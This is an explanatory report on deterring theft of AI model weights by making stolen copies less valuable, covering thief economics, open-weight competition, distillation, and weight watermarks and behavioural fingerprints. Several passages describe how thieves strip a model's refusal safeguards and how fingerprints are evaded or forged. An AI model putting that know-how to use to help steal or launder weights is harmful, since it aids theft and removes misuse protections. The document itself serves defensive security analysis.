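# Deterring theft of AI model weights by making stolen copies less valuable

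## What stolen model weights are worth, and to whom

An AI model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell only the models' answers. If someone else obtains a copy, the company loses a business advantage, and if the model has dangerous abilities, other people may suffer much greater harm.

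Devaluation reduces what a thief gains from stolen weights, whereas most security work on weights is prevention (keeping thieves away from the file) or detection (noticing a break-in or a copy in circulation). A company can watermark the weights so that it can recognise a copy, change them so that the model works badly without a key, or remove an ability that thieves want. These measures can deter theft, because a thief who expects too little from the copy may not attempt it. They can also mitigate the harm from a theft that goes ahead, whether or not the thief knew about them beforehand. The categories overlap a little, because a watermark is mainly a means of detection and devalues a copy only to the extent that being traceable makes the copy harder to sell or use openly.

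No experiment has measured whether making stolen weights less valuable deters theft. The effect has to be inferred from tests on models and from the longer record of what happened when manufacturers and governments made other goods, such as phones, cars, rhino horn and opioids, less rewarding to steal or misuse. How well this evidence applies depends on what the thief wanted the weights for.

### Why the file is worth stealing

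Someone who steals the weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the best of its day, avoids the high cost of training it and pays only the much lower cost of running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American policy research institute RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for about 16 trillion tokens.

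RAND lists only two things a thief needs besides the weights file: the computing power to run it and the architecture, which is the layout into which the numbers fit. An engineer might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up on the theft of training methods, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that a stolen weights file gives the thief "immediate, deployable capability". A stolen training method can be applied to one generation of models after another, but the thief has to find the chips, data and engineers first.

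Stolen weights are also appealing because the holder can fine-tune them, which means training the finished model further on a small amount of data, at a fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning lets the holder adapt the model to purposes its maker would refuse. It is also the obvious way to repair a copy that the maker has deliberately spoiled.

### What a thief can do with a copy

The most obvious use of stolen weights is to run the model privately. Frontier weights take up terabytes. Based on the capacities in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, each terabyte fills the memory of four of Nvidia's Rubin chips or seven of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chips, before the model handles any requests. The thief also needs serving software, which spreads the model across chips and feeds it requests. Free versions exist, but someone has to adapt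 them to an unpublished architecture. Unlike a paying customer, the thief can use the model without the developer's oversight. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, reported that Anthropic had banned accounts for using its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic could do this partly because the requests went through its own systems.

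Someone who runs a stolen model privately can also strip its safeguards, the trained habit of refusing dangerous requests. This takes little besides the file, and people routinely do it to published models. CBS News found that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", slang for a model altered to stop it refusing. How much a thief would pay for this depends on what they could buy legally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Anthropic's flagship, Fable 5.2, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. It costs the same, but Anthropic sells it mainly to organisations that pass its verification, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). For someone who would fail those checks, stolen weights offer a way to use the model without safeguards that no subscription provides.

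Building a product on stolen weights takes far more resources than using them privately. Every customer adds to the load, so the thief needs a data centre rather than a few machines, as well as staff, a way to take payment and a country where the owner cannot enforce its legal rights. The product also exposes the model's behaviour to the public, so the owner may recognise it.

A thief can sell stolen weights without having any chips, but the buyer must have them, believe the file is genuine, and accept that the thief can sell it again. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who cannot use a stolen training method might sell it to someone better equipped, and the same should be true of weights. A rival laboratory may care more about studying the copy than about using it. Weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, and the laboratory can run as many test questions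 as it likes on a private copy without risking a ban. This kind of study requires researchers, but it is valuable even if nobody outside the laboratory ever uses the stolen model.

A thief needs only an internet connection to publish the weights. Publishing them earns the thief attention, or the satisfaction of hurting the owner, and it cannot be undone. In 2024, RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and both models' weights ended up online. The first was LLaMA, which Meta had been sharing with approved researchers until someone published it in March 2023. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, in January 2024. Meta published the weights of later Llama models itself. RAND's count would not include thefts that stayed secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the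 vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

### Who might take it

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The classes don't cover what attackers want, so the last column here is inferred from their means.

| Class | Size of the operation | Typical actors | Likely use of stolen weights |
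|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | Publishing; few could run a frontier model |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | Selling or publishing |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | Criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Private running without safeguards, selling, a rival's product or research; for some insiders, publishing |
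| OC4 | About 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Private running, study, passing the copy to domestic companies |
| OC5 | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | As for OC4, with unreleased models a likelier target |

These budgets cover only the theft. A lone hacker who got hold of a frontier model would probably have no machine to run it on, so the file would be worth only what a better-equipped buyer would pay him. For a state, a $10 million operation is cheap compared with the training costs above. A $1 billion operation costs five times as much as training Gemini Ultra did, so a government that spends that much presumably either lacks the chips to train its own model or wants something a training budget would not buy,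 such as a rival's unreleased model.

Insiders fit the scale worst. RAND groups them with crime syndicates because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. But an employee with a grievance and one with an offer from a competitor want different things from the weights, so a measure that makes the weights less valuable to one may not affect the other.

### What the thief could have without stealing

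A stolen copy is worth only what it adds to the thief's outside option, the best alternative available without the theft. In 2026 that option is very good, partly because developers of open-weight models publish their weights for anyone to download for free. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's front-end coding tests, and promised to release the weights within two weeks, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By October, researchers had used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each, as listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A criminal who wants a model for such attacks may not need to steal one.

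The other route is distillation, which means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. Developers use it legitimately to make small models out of their own large ones, but it also works on a competitor's model through paid access, without the weights. In September 2026, three US agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory on the practice, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies put the total at billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. By their account, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that then rivalled it. They believe distillation saved the companies time and money.

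Anthropic had already traced more than 16 million exchanges to over 24,000 fraudulent accounts run by three of the six, Just Security reported. Several leading Chinese laboratories reject the claim that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI dates their releases to August and September 2025. This discrepancy is a reason to treat the advisory's details with care, but hardly a reason to doubt that distillation happens on a large scale.

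An imitation of a model is usually worse than the original, and the imitator needs hardware to train it as well as to run it. But a company able to serve a frontier model to customers tends to have that hardware already, and can get much of the benefit of stealing the weights by imitating the model instead.

The agencies' advice to US companies includes devaluing distillation by altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. The methods in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) include limiting the depth of the reasoning, making the style inconsistent and silently routing the suspect to a weaker model. If this works, distillation becomes less useful and stolen weights become worth more by comparison, so some would-be distillers might turn to theft. Criminologists call such a move to another target or method displacement.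 No one has observed it here, and the
 prediction is a deduction from incentives.

### How fast a stolen copy ages

A stolen model loses value even if its owner does nothing to it, because the open-weight models available as alternatives keep improving. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight models available on 3 December 2026 and looked up when a proprietary model had first reached the same score on a common index. A proprietary model had reached the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, 93 days earlier, and that of Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, 177 days earlier.

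Suppose, using his dates, that a thief had copied Claude Fable 5.1 on its release at the start of September. On 4 November, 64 days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Fable 5.1's score. On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored higher than Fable 5.1 and, according to TecAdmin's price list, cost a fifth less. The thief would have had an advantage over users of free models for about nine weeks, and would have spent some of that time finding chips and getting the model to run. Meanwhile, training an equivalent model from scratch was also becoming cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

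A nine-week lag is probably too short to be a general rule. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Its main estimate allowed for statistical error, and the lag rose to six months on a stricter test that required the open model to score higher outright. Even six months may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which developers can target. The gap is almost twice what public tests show, according to *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, placed the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026. Tom's Hardware expects the Chinese lag to reach as much as nine months, as Washington restricts the rental of advanced chips and American companies strengthen their defences against distillation.

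The lag also depends on which ability is measured. Kimi K3 may have matched the frontier in some coding tests, but government testers found it significantly below the most recent frontier models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the best open-weight model four to seven months behind on such tasks, down from six to ten, and Epoch AI's figure in October was six to seven. A thief who wants a hacking tool therefore gets a longer head start from the theft than one who wants a general assistant.

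All these measurements compare models that the public can use. A company's unreleased model may be further ahead, which would give someone who steals it before launch more time to use it before free models catch up. A stolen copy also keeps all its abilities as it ages. If it can help with a dangerous task that no free model can manage, it stays valuable to someone who wants that help until a free model can provide it. Stealing the model for that help then becomes pointless, but the help is available to everyone.

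## How much value must be removed to deter a thief

The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted in 1974). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when it promises more than the same time and resources would bring in another activity. Suppose that Y is the offender's gain, counting satisfaction as well as money, p is the chance of conviction, and f is the punishment expressed in money. The offence is then worth

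p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where U converts an amount of money into how much the offender cares about it. The formula averages the outcome with a conviction and the outcome without one, weighting each by how likely it is. On this view offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, and their basic motivation is the same.

Becker concentrated on the probability of conviction, p, and the severity of punishment, f, which governments can change through policing and sentencing. Neither is much use against a foreign intelligence agency that steals model weights, because courts are unlikely to convict its staff. Devaluation lowers the thief's gain, Y, so it can work even if nobody catches the thief.

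Criminologists call making a crime less rewarding "denying benefits". Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, lists it among sixteen techniques for making particular crimes harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable. One of his examples is the New York subway, which cleaned graffiti off its cars immediately so that the painters never saw their work on display. This took away a reward that had no market price. A later list, POP Center's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, adds speed humps, which presumably spoil the fun of driving fast. In Clarke's definition, offenders judge how rewarding a crime is, so a measure that they don't notice or don't believe in has no preventive effect.

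Hotels make their clothes hangers useless elsewhere by leaving off the hook, so that they fit only the loops on the hotel's own rail. *Reducing the rewards of shoplifting* (DiLonardo and Clarke, 1996) opens with this example, then tests ink tags, which stain a garment if a shoplifter forces them off. An American clothing chain replaced its electronic alarm tags with ink tags in four shops that had heavy losses. A year later, missing stock had fallen in every shop, and overall from 4.5% of sales to 2.4%. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Shops chosen for heavy losses often improve anyway, and the chain began weekly tag counts at the same time, which may have made staff more watchful. Missing stock also includes employee theft and bookkeeping errors. After five years there were signs that the tags were working slightly less well, possibly because shoplifters were learning to defeat them.

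Market prices provide better evidence that thieves respond to rewards. Draca, Koutmeridis and Machin (2019), in *The Changing Returns to Crime*, matched London police records of stolen property from 2002 to 2012 with the retail prices of 44 kinds of consumer goods. When the price of a good fell by 10%, thefts of it fell by about 3.5% on average, and most of the response came within three months. For metals, thefts changed by a larger percentage than the price did. Nobody was deliberately devaluing these goods, and the results don't show how many thieves would give up if a good lost nearly all its value. They are also averages over many thieves, so they don't show how any one thief decides.

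### The choice facing one thief

A single thief either attempts a theft or doesn't. For model weights, the choice depends on five quantities:

- V, the value of an intact copy above the thief's outside option
- d, the share of V that devaluation removes
- R, the cost of repairing a devalued copy so that it is as good as an intact one
- s, the chance that the attempt succeeds
- K, the cost of the attempt, including the expected punishment

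The thief still has to pay to run the model, so V is what remains after running costs. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) equates the value of stolen weights with the training cost that the thief avoids. If developers improve their models mainly by using more computing power on each answer, a thief has to pay for that too, and the weights alone are worth less. Avoided training cost is a suitable measure for a thief who could have trained a similar model. A state that could not may value the weights far more, since the theft could erase years of a rival's technological lead, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out.

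Once thieves have the file, they can use it as it is, repair it or throw it away, and they will do whichever pays best. The residual value W is therefore

W = max((1 − d)V, V − R, 0),

and a thief makes the attempt only if sW > K. This simplifies Becker's formula by assuming that the thief is indifferent to risk, and so values one chance in ten of $5 million at exactly $500,000. Becker inferred that offenders tend to like risk, because the likelihood of conviction seems to deter them more than the severity of the punishment. A thief who likes risk would accept worse odds, and deterring him would take more devaluation than the formula implies.

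Nobody has measured these quantities for a real theft of weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there had been no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, though the report evidently does not count leaks such as LLaMA's. The figures in this table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Thief | V | s | K | Least a stolen copy must be worth (K/s) | Value removed must exceed | Repair cost must exceed |
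|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal seller | $5m | 0.1 | $0.3m | $3m | 40% | $2m |
| Rival firm | $200m | 0.2 | $10m | $50m | 75% | $150m |
| State | $5bn | 0.5 | $50m | $100m | 98% | $4.9bn |

The criminal has one chance in ten of getting a file worth $5 million, so the attempt is worth $500,000 on average and costs $300,000. He breaks even if the file is worth $3 million. To deter him, the developer has to remove more than $2 million of the value, or 40%. In general, if the thief cannot repair the copy, devaluation deters only when

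d > 1 − K/(sV).

Below that threshold, devaluation makes the theft less profitable but doesn't prevent it. If the developer removes 30% of the value, the criminal's expected profit falls from $200,000 to $50,000, and he still goes ahead. At 50% he gives up, but the firm and the state still go ahead. At 80% only the state does, and it is very hard to deter. A copy that keeps 3% of its value is worth $150 million to the state, so a 50% chance of getting it is worth $75 million, which is more than the operation costs. Although each thief's decision is all or nothing, a large population of thieves with different thresholds would produce the kind of gradual response that Draca and colleagues found.

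Better ordinary security reduces the share of value that must be removed. If it halves the rival firm's chance of success to 0.1, a stolen copy must be worth $100 million to justify the attempt, so removing 50% of the value is enough. The same improvement lowers the state's threshold only from 98% to 96%. Better free models also help because they reduce V. At the original 0.2 chance of success, the firm won't try to steal even unmodified weights if they would add less than $50 million to what it already has.

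### When the thief can repair the copy

These thresholds assume that the thief cannot restore what the developer removed. Suppose instead that anyone can repair the copy for $20 million. The criminal wouldn't pay for the repair, because even an intact copy is worth only $5 million to him, so removing more than 40% of the value still deters him. After subtracting the cost of the repair, the copy would be worth $180 million to the firm and $4.98 billion to the state. For the firm, a one-in-five chance of getting $180 million is worth $36 million, far more than the $10 million cost of the attempt. No value of d deters the firm or the state, even if the copy is useless until it is repaired.

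In effect, devaluation costs the thief the smaller of dV and R. To deter the theft, both must therefore exceed V − K/s, which gives the repair costs in the table's last column. Once dV is larger than R, damaging the copy more severely adds no deterrence, and the developer should try to make the damage harder to undo.

A repair cost of $4.9 billion would be about 25 times what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra. Fine-tuning should cost far less, unless the state lacks something it can't quickly buy, such as chips. The $150 million needed to deter the firm is more plausible, particularly because repair takes time and stolen models lose value as they age. Suppose the firm would earn its $200 million evenly over the six months before free models catch up. Each month of repair would then cost it $33 million in lost earnings, in addition to a one-time $20 million for engineers and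 computing. A two-month repair would cost $87 million, and the firm would still attempt the theft. A four-month repair would cost $153 million, just enough to deter it.

Thieves can also share a repair. If one of them publishes the repaired copy, R falls to nearly zero for everyone else, and anyone who wants to use the model can get its full value by downloading that copy instead of stealing the model. Criminals can no longer sell the model, since nobody will pay for a free file. Attempts to steal it might therefore stop altogether, even though the devaluation has failed completely.

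If the thief shares only the repair method, others still have to steal the weights, but they can reuse the method on the developer's next model, or on another company's model with the same protection. With repair nearly free, the criminal in the example can again expect a profit of $200,000, however much value the developer removes. He would be willing to pay anything less than $2 million for the method if he paid only after a successful theft. Someone who spent $20 million developing it would need to sell it to eleven successful criminals to recover the cost, which would take about 110 attempts if one in ten succeeds. Criminals alone probably couldn't support such a market. But a firm or state that had already developed the method for its own use could share it at almost no cost.

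Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (2003), model a thief who discovers a flaw in a widely used program and robs one victim after another until someone notices and the manufacturer fixes it. If each theft brings an average net gain of g and has a probability P of exposing the flaw, the flaw is worth g/P to the thief, so doubling the chance of exposure halves its value. A developer that learns how thieves are repairing its models can change the protection on the next one, but it cannot patch a copy that someone has already taken. Schechter and Smith recommend that organisations use different defences from one another, so that an attack on one is less likely to work on the rest. Developers could vary how they devalue their weights for the same reason.

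### Partial and full devaluation

The same change to a model can remove very different shares of its value for different thieves. Removing the model's hacking skills might take away almost everything a criminal wanted, while a rival firm could still build a good general assistant from it. Each thief therefore has a different d as well as a different threshold.

Some of the thief's reward may not depend on the copy's value. Schechter and Smith note that competitors can profit from the victim's losses, and that terrorists value the damage even if they get nothing else from the theft. The rival firm needs $50 million to break even, so if it expected to gain $60 million from the disruption and embarrassment a theft would cause, it would steal the weights even if the copy were useless.

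Partial devaluation can also fail to reduce the number of theft attempts. If a company's security already keeps out everyone except states, halving the value of its weights may deter nobody, because the criminals who would have given up couldn't get in anyway. A state that stole the weights would still get a less valuable copy, so the measure would reduce the harm.

Full devaluation makes a stolen copy worthless unless the thief also gets something else, usually a key. Suppose a locked copy is useless without its key, nobody can repair it, and the key is as hard to steal as the weights. The criminal then has a one in 100 chance of getting both, the firm one in 25, and the state one in four. Their expected gains are $50,000, $8 million and $1.25 billion. The criminal and the firm would give up even if stealing the key cost nothing, but the state would go ahead even if its total costs doubled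 to $100 million.

This calculation assumes that stealing the weights makes it no easier to steal the key. If the key sits on the same server, an intruder may get both, in which case the original odds apply. An insider with access to both would also avoid the extra difficulty. Splitting the value between two files therefore helps only to the extent that the company protects them separately.

### What the thief believes

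The thief must estimate all these quantities before the theft. Someone who has never heard of a lock on the weights will assume that d is zero, make the attempt and discover the lock afterwards. A secret measure can reduce the harm from such a theft but cannot deter it. It can deter later thieves only if word gets out.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes the same problem with secret weapons. A weapon can't deter opponents who don't know about it, and they may not believe a bare claim that it exists. Demonstrating it may show them how to defeat it. In the 1960s, for example, the United States could track Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make them quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed this to the Soviet Union, and the United States took years to recover some of the tracking ability it then lost.

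Suppose a developer announces that stolen copies won't work at all, and a thief who sees no way to repair one believes this with probability b. The expected value of a stolen copy is then (1 − b)V. The criminal gives up if b is above 40%, the firm if it is above 75%, and the state if it is above 98%. A bluff might therefore deter a criminal, but a state is unlikely to be that sure of anything a company announces, and it may be able to check.

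Publicity seems to have helped property marking reduce burglary. Clarke cites a project in three small Welsh communities where residents marked their property, the media covered the project extensively, and reported burglaries fell by nearly half. Property marking had a mixed record in the United States. The Welsh result doesn't separate the effect of the marks from that of the publicity, but an experiment on computer networks did test a defence separately from the warning about it. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed data from 123 professional security testers who spent a day attacking a simulated network of 50 machines. For some testers, the network also contained 50 decoys that looked like real machines but couldn't be broken into. The organisers warned some of the testers with decoys, and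 some of those without, that there might be deception on the network.

| What the testers faced | Average alerts for attacks on real machines through a well-known Windows flaw | Average successful attacks they reported | Total failure messages from attacks on that flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 3.87 | 8.4 | 1,121 |
| No decoys, warning (a bluff) | 3.82 | 4.8 | 1,092 |
| Decoys, no warning | 2.90 | 2.3 | 3,015 |
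| Decoys and warning | 0.87 | 1.9 | 1,098 |

Decoys with a warning reduced attacks on real machines the most. Warning testers about decoys that weren't there barely changed the number of alerts. Those testers reported fewer successes than testers who faced neither decoys nor a warning, but the significant difference that Ferguson-Walter and colleagues report is between networks with and without decoys. Testers who faced decoys without a warning produced nearly three times as many failure messages as any other group. The researchers think these testers blamed themselves or their tools and kept trying. Secretly corrupted weights might waste a thief's time in the same way.

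The warning also had a drawback. Warned testers touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 for unwarned testers, apparently because some went looking for the deception. Thieves who know that a developer has tampered with its weights would presumably look for the tampering too. The experiment cannot show whether a warning deters people from attacking, because the testers were there to attack.

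If a developer falsely claims that stolen copies are damaged, a thief who has the weights can find out by testing them. If the model is on public sale, he can ask his copy and the official version the same questions and compare the answers. This would quickly reveal crude damage but might miss a fault that appears only in rare tasks. He can't make this comparison if the model is unreleased. If one thief finds that his copy works perfectly and says so, other thieves have little reason to believe the developer's next announcement.

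A developer might also reduce the value to thieves of only some copies of its weights and keep secret which ones. The best-known precedent is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Ayres and Levitt point out in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* that visible precautions may push thieves towards unprotected victims, while hidden ones may protect everyone because thieves can't tell which cars have them. They found that LoJack was associated with a sharp fall in car theft in central cities. In Boston, thefts fell by half after LoJack was introduced, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*. But tracking a stolen car also makes it easier to catch the thief, so the fall can't be attributed to lost value alone.

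Treating a share q of the copies has the same effect on the calculation as making a claim the thief believes with probability q. If treated copies are worthless and can't be repaired, and the thief takes a copy at random, the developer has to treat more than 40% of all copies to deter the criminal, more than 75% to deter the firm and more than 98% to deter the state.

A thief can test what he took and try again if it is spoiled, but this doesn't change the thresholds as long as each new attempt costs as much as the last and has the same odds. Being able to take several copies in one break-in matters much more. Suppose that 90% of the copies are spoiled and the criminal takes ten at random. He has about a 65% chance of getting at least one good copy, and he needs only 60% to make the attempt worthwhile. This assumes that taking ten is no harder than taking one, but copying terabytes of weights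 ten times would be slow and conspicuous. A more serious weakness is that the copies serving customers have to work, so a thief who knows which machines hold them doesn't have to guess, unless those copies depend on a key that he can't take with them.

How much a developer should reveal depends partly on whether the measure still works once thieves know about it. A lock that relies on a well-guarded key may still work, whereas hidden corruption may fail once thieves know what to look for. Green and Long advise concealing a capability that is irreplaceable and cheap to counter, and revealing one that has substitutes and that the opponent would be slow to counter. They also describe a compromise from the 1980s, when the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked while misleading it about how. A model developer could do something similar without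 the deception by asking outside experts to try to repair a protected copy and publishing only how much they spent and how far they got. This would make the developer's claims of protection more credible without revealing the mechanism, though a low repair cost would encourage thieves.

Announcing a measure may also deter criminals, but it gives a state that intends to steal the weights anyway time to prepare a way to repair its copy. A developer that worries mainly about states therefore has reason to keep the details secret.

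## Watermarks and fingerprints

Watermarks devalue a stolen copy only by making it traceable, so how much they deter theft depends on whether the mark survives and how much exposure would hurt the thief. Developers could adopt watermarks quickly because they are cheap and some can be added to a finished model without retraining. However, watermarks remove almost none of the model's value for a thief who keeps it private.

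### Marking the weights

The usual way to hide a message in weights is to spread it thinly over a great many of them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a version they call forensic watermarking. Their message is 128 bits long and gives the time and origin of the copy, such as the data centre or server that held it. The method works roughly like this:

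1. The owner adds check bits to the message, so that it is still possible to rebuild it after misreading a few bits. The result is a string of 511 bits.
2. For each bit, a secret key picks a large set of weights and gives each one a plus or a minus.
3. The owner nudges each chosen weight very slightly, following the pattern of pluses and minuses if the bit is 1 and reversing it if the bit is 0.
4. To read a bit from a suspect file, the owner multiplies each chosen weight by its plus or minus and adds up the results. A positive total means 1 and a negative total means 0. The check bits then correct any mistakes.

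This works because the nudges add up, while the weights' ordinary values are unrelated to the secret pattern and mostly cancel out. Suppose the weights in a layer have a standard deviation of σ and the owner uses R of them. Brown and colleagues set each nudge at 6σ/√R, so together the nudges add 6σ√R to the total, while the ordinary values add a random amount of about σ√R. With a million weights, each has to move by only 0.6% of σ.

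Fine-tuning also changes the weights, which could make the message harder to read. To prevent this, the researchers ran one batch of text through the layer, calculated the direction in which training would move the weights, and removed the part of the mark that lay in that direction. The calculation took about 0.1 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip once the weights and data were in place, so a company could give each server's copy its own message. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens (roughly 900,000 words), fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the decoder recovered the entire message.

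The safety margin may be thinner than this suggests. A code of this type with 64 check bits can reliably repair only about seven wrong bits in 511, or 1.4%, so the errors that reached the decoder must have been well below the 3% ceiling. However, the code has room for 447 bits of message, and a developer could use some of the spare space for stronger correction. Brown and colleagues marked a single layer, assuming that others would behave similarly. They didn't test deliberate removal, so their result applies to a thief who fine-tunes the copy for his own purposes without trying to remove the mark.

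The owner also can't read this kind of mark without the suspect file. The owner can get that file if the thief publishes the weights, but not if the thief keeps them on his own server and sells only the model's answers.

### Marking the model's behaviour

An owner who can only put questions to a suspect model needs a fingerprint that shows in its replies. The simplest is a secret prompt with a set reply. One scheme, EditMF, teaches the model the name of the main character in a made-up novel by a made-up author. The owner then asks the suspect model for the name, which an unrelated model has almost no chance of guessing. This kind of fingerprint carries much less information than a message in the weights, but the owner can check it through any chat window. Another scheme, Chain&Hash, chooses the replies with a cryptographic procedure, which makes it harder for someone to pick out an odd answer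 afterwards and call it a fingerprint.

A subtler kind of fingerprint is statistical. The owner uses a secret key to sort the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, in a split that depends on the preceding token, and trains the model to prefer green tokens in a chosen domain, such as French. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, 400 tokens of ordinary French should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about nine. A count of 150 would be nearly six standard deviations too high. The owner can also pool the answers to many questions, so no single answer has to look suspicious.

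This can make the model worse for the owner's own customers. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a fingerprint of this type in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The fingerprinted model's accuracy on French test questions had barely fallen, from 64% to 61%. But when it wrote stories in French, its perplexity, a standard measure on which lower is better, rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and its score from an AI judge fell from 7.76 to 3.73. Halving the strength of the preference for green tokens still left perplexity more than twice as high as in the unmarked model, and halving it again made the fingerprint too faint to detect reliably. Hwang and colleagues got a better trade-off between quality and detectability by favouring green tokens only where the model already considered them almost as good as its first choice.

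*Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes "staining", a method that changes a few of an image model's weights directly and can also be used to build a lock. The owner inserts a detector, an artificial neuron with randomly chosen weights, and then searches for an input that activates it strongly to use as the secret trigger.

Ordinary images should almost never set off the detector, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is unlikely to line up with any of them. Sutton and colleagues prove a bound on how often it could happen. For a layer with a large number of dimensions n, the probability is at most about

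T / (n(A − m)²),

where T measures how much ordinary images vary inside the model, m is the length of their average, and A is the response that counts as a detection. More dimensions or a stronger trigger response therefore mean fewer false alarms. A second bound uses test images to certify a detector already in place. If 2,000 independent test images produce no false alarm, it guarantees a rate below about 4.4%; a million would bring that down to about 0.24%. These are worst cases, and in the experiments no ordinary image set off a detector as strongly as the trigger did.

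Neither bound measures the chance of accusing an innocent company, because an unrelated model doesn't contain the detector. Forgery is the more serious problem. Anyone who has the weights can add their own stain after training, and Sutton and colleagues say this is easy with every known staining method. A thief could therefore stain the stolen copy and claim to be its owner. To refute this, the real owner would need other evidence, such as an older copy without the thief's stain.

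### Whether the marks survive a determined thief

Fingerprints tend to survive routine changes to a model. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models still had their fingerprints after fine-tuning on either of two public datasets. The fingerprints also survived quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Thieves who know about fingerprints can damage them much more than these changes do.

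The broadest test of whether fingerprints withstand attack is *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* by Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025). They attacked ten fingerprinting schemes, using Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They assumed that the thief has the weights, sells access to the model and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the secret prompts and has no other model of the same quality. They also assumed that the owner can only send prompts to the stolen model and read its answers.

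The thief evaded every check for eight of the ten schemes, 94% of the checks for EditMF, and 65% for a statistical scheme. In most cases the model lost no more than about a tenth of its accuracy on standard tests, so the thief could still sell a good product. However, Nasery and colleagues calculated these rates per question. An owner can ask several questions, and even one correct answer about a novel that doesn't exist would be hard to explain unless the model was stolen. If an owner had 16 EditMF fingerprints and each failed independently 94% of the time, there would be a 63% chance that at least one worked.

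A fingerprint also weakens if its prompts leak. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), an attacker who knew half of the secret prompts could train the model until it no longer gave any of the set replies to those prompts. Fingerprints that spread their evidence over more prompts held up better, because the attacker could erase only the part of the evidence they had seen.

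A test on robot-control models suggests that removing a watermark can make a stolen model perform worse. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) gave an attacker both the weights and the owner's detection tool. In the removal attempt that harmed the robot's performance least, its success rate still fell from 82% to 66%. The detection score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.999 to 0.570 for a single run but stayed at 0.999 when several runs were pooled. If language models behaved the same way, a thief would have to choose between a traceable copy and a worse one, so the watermark would partly devalue the stolen weights. The results of Nasery and colleagues suggest that most existing fingerprints for language models fall well short of this.

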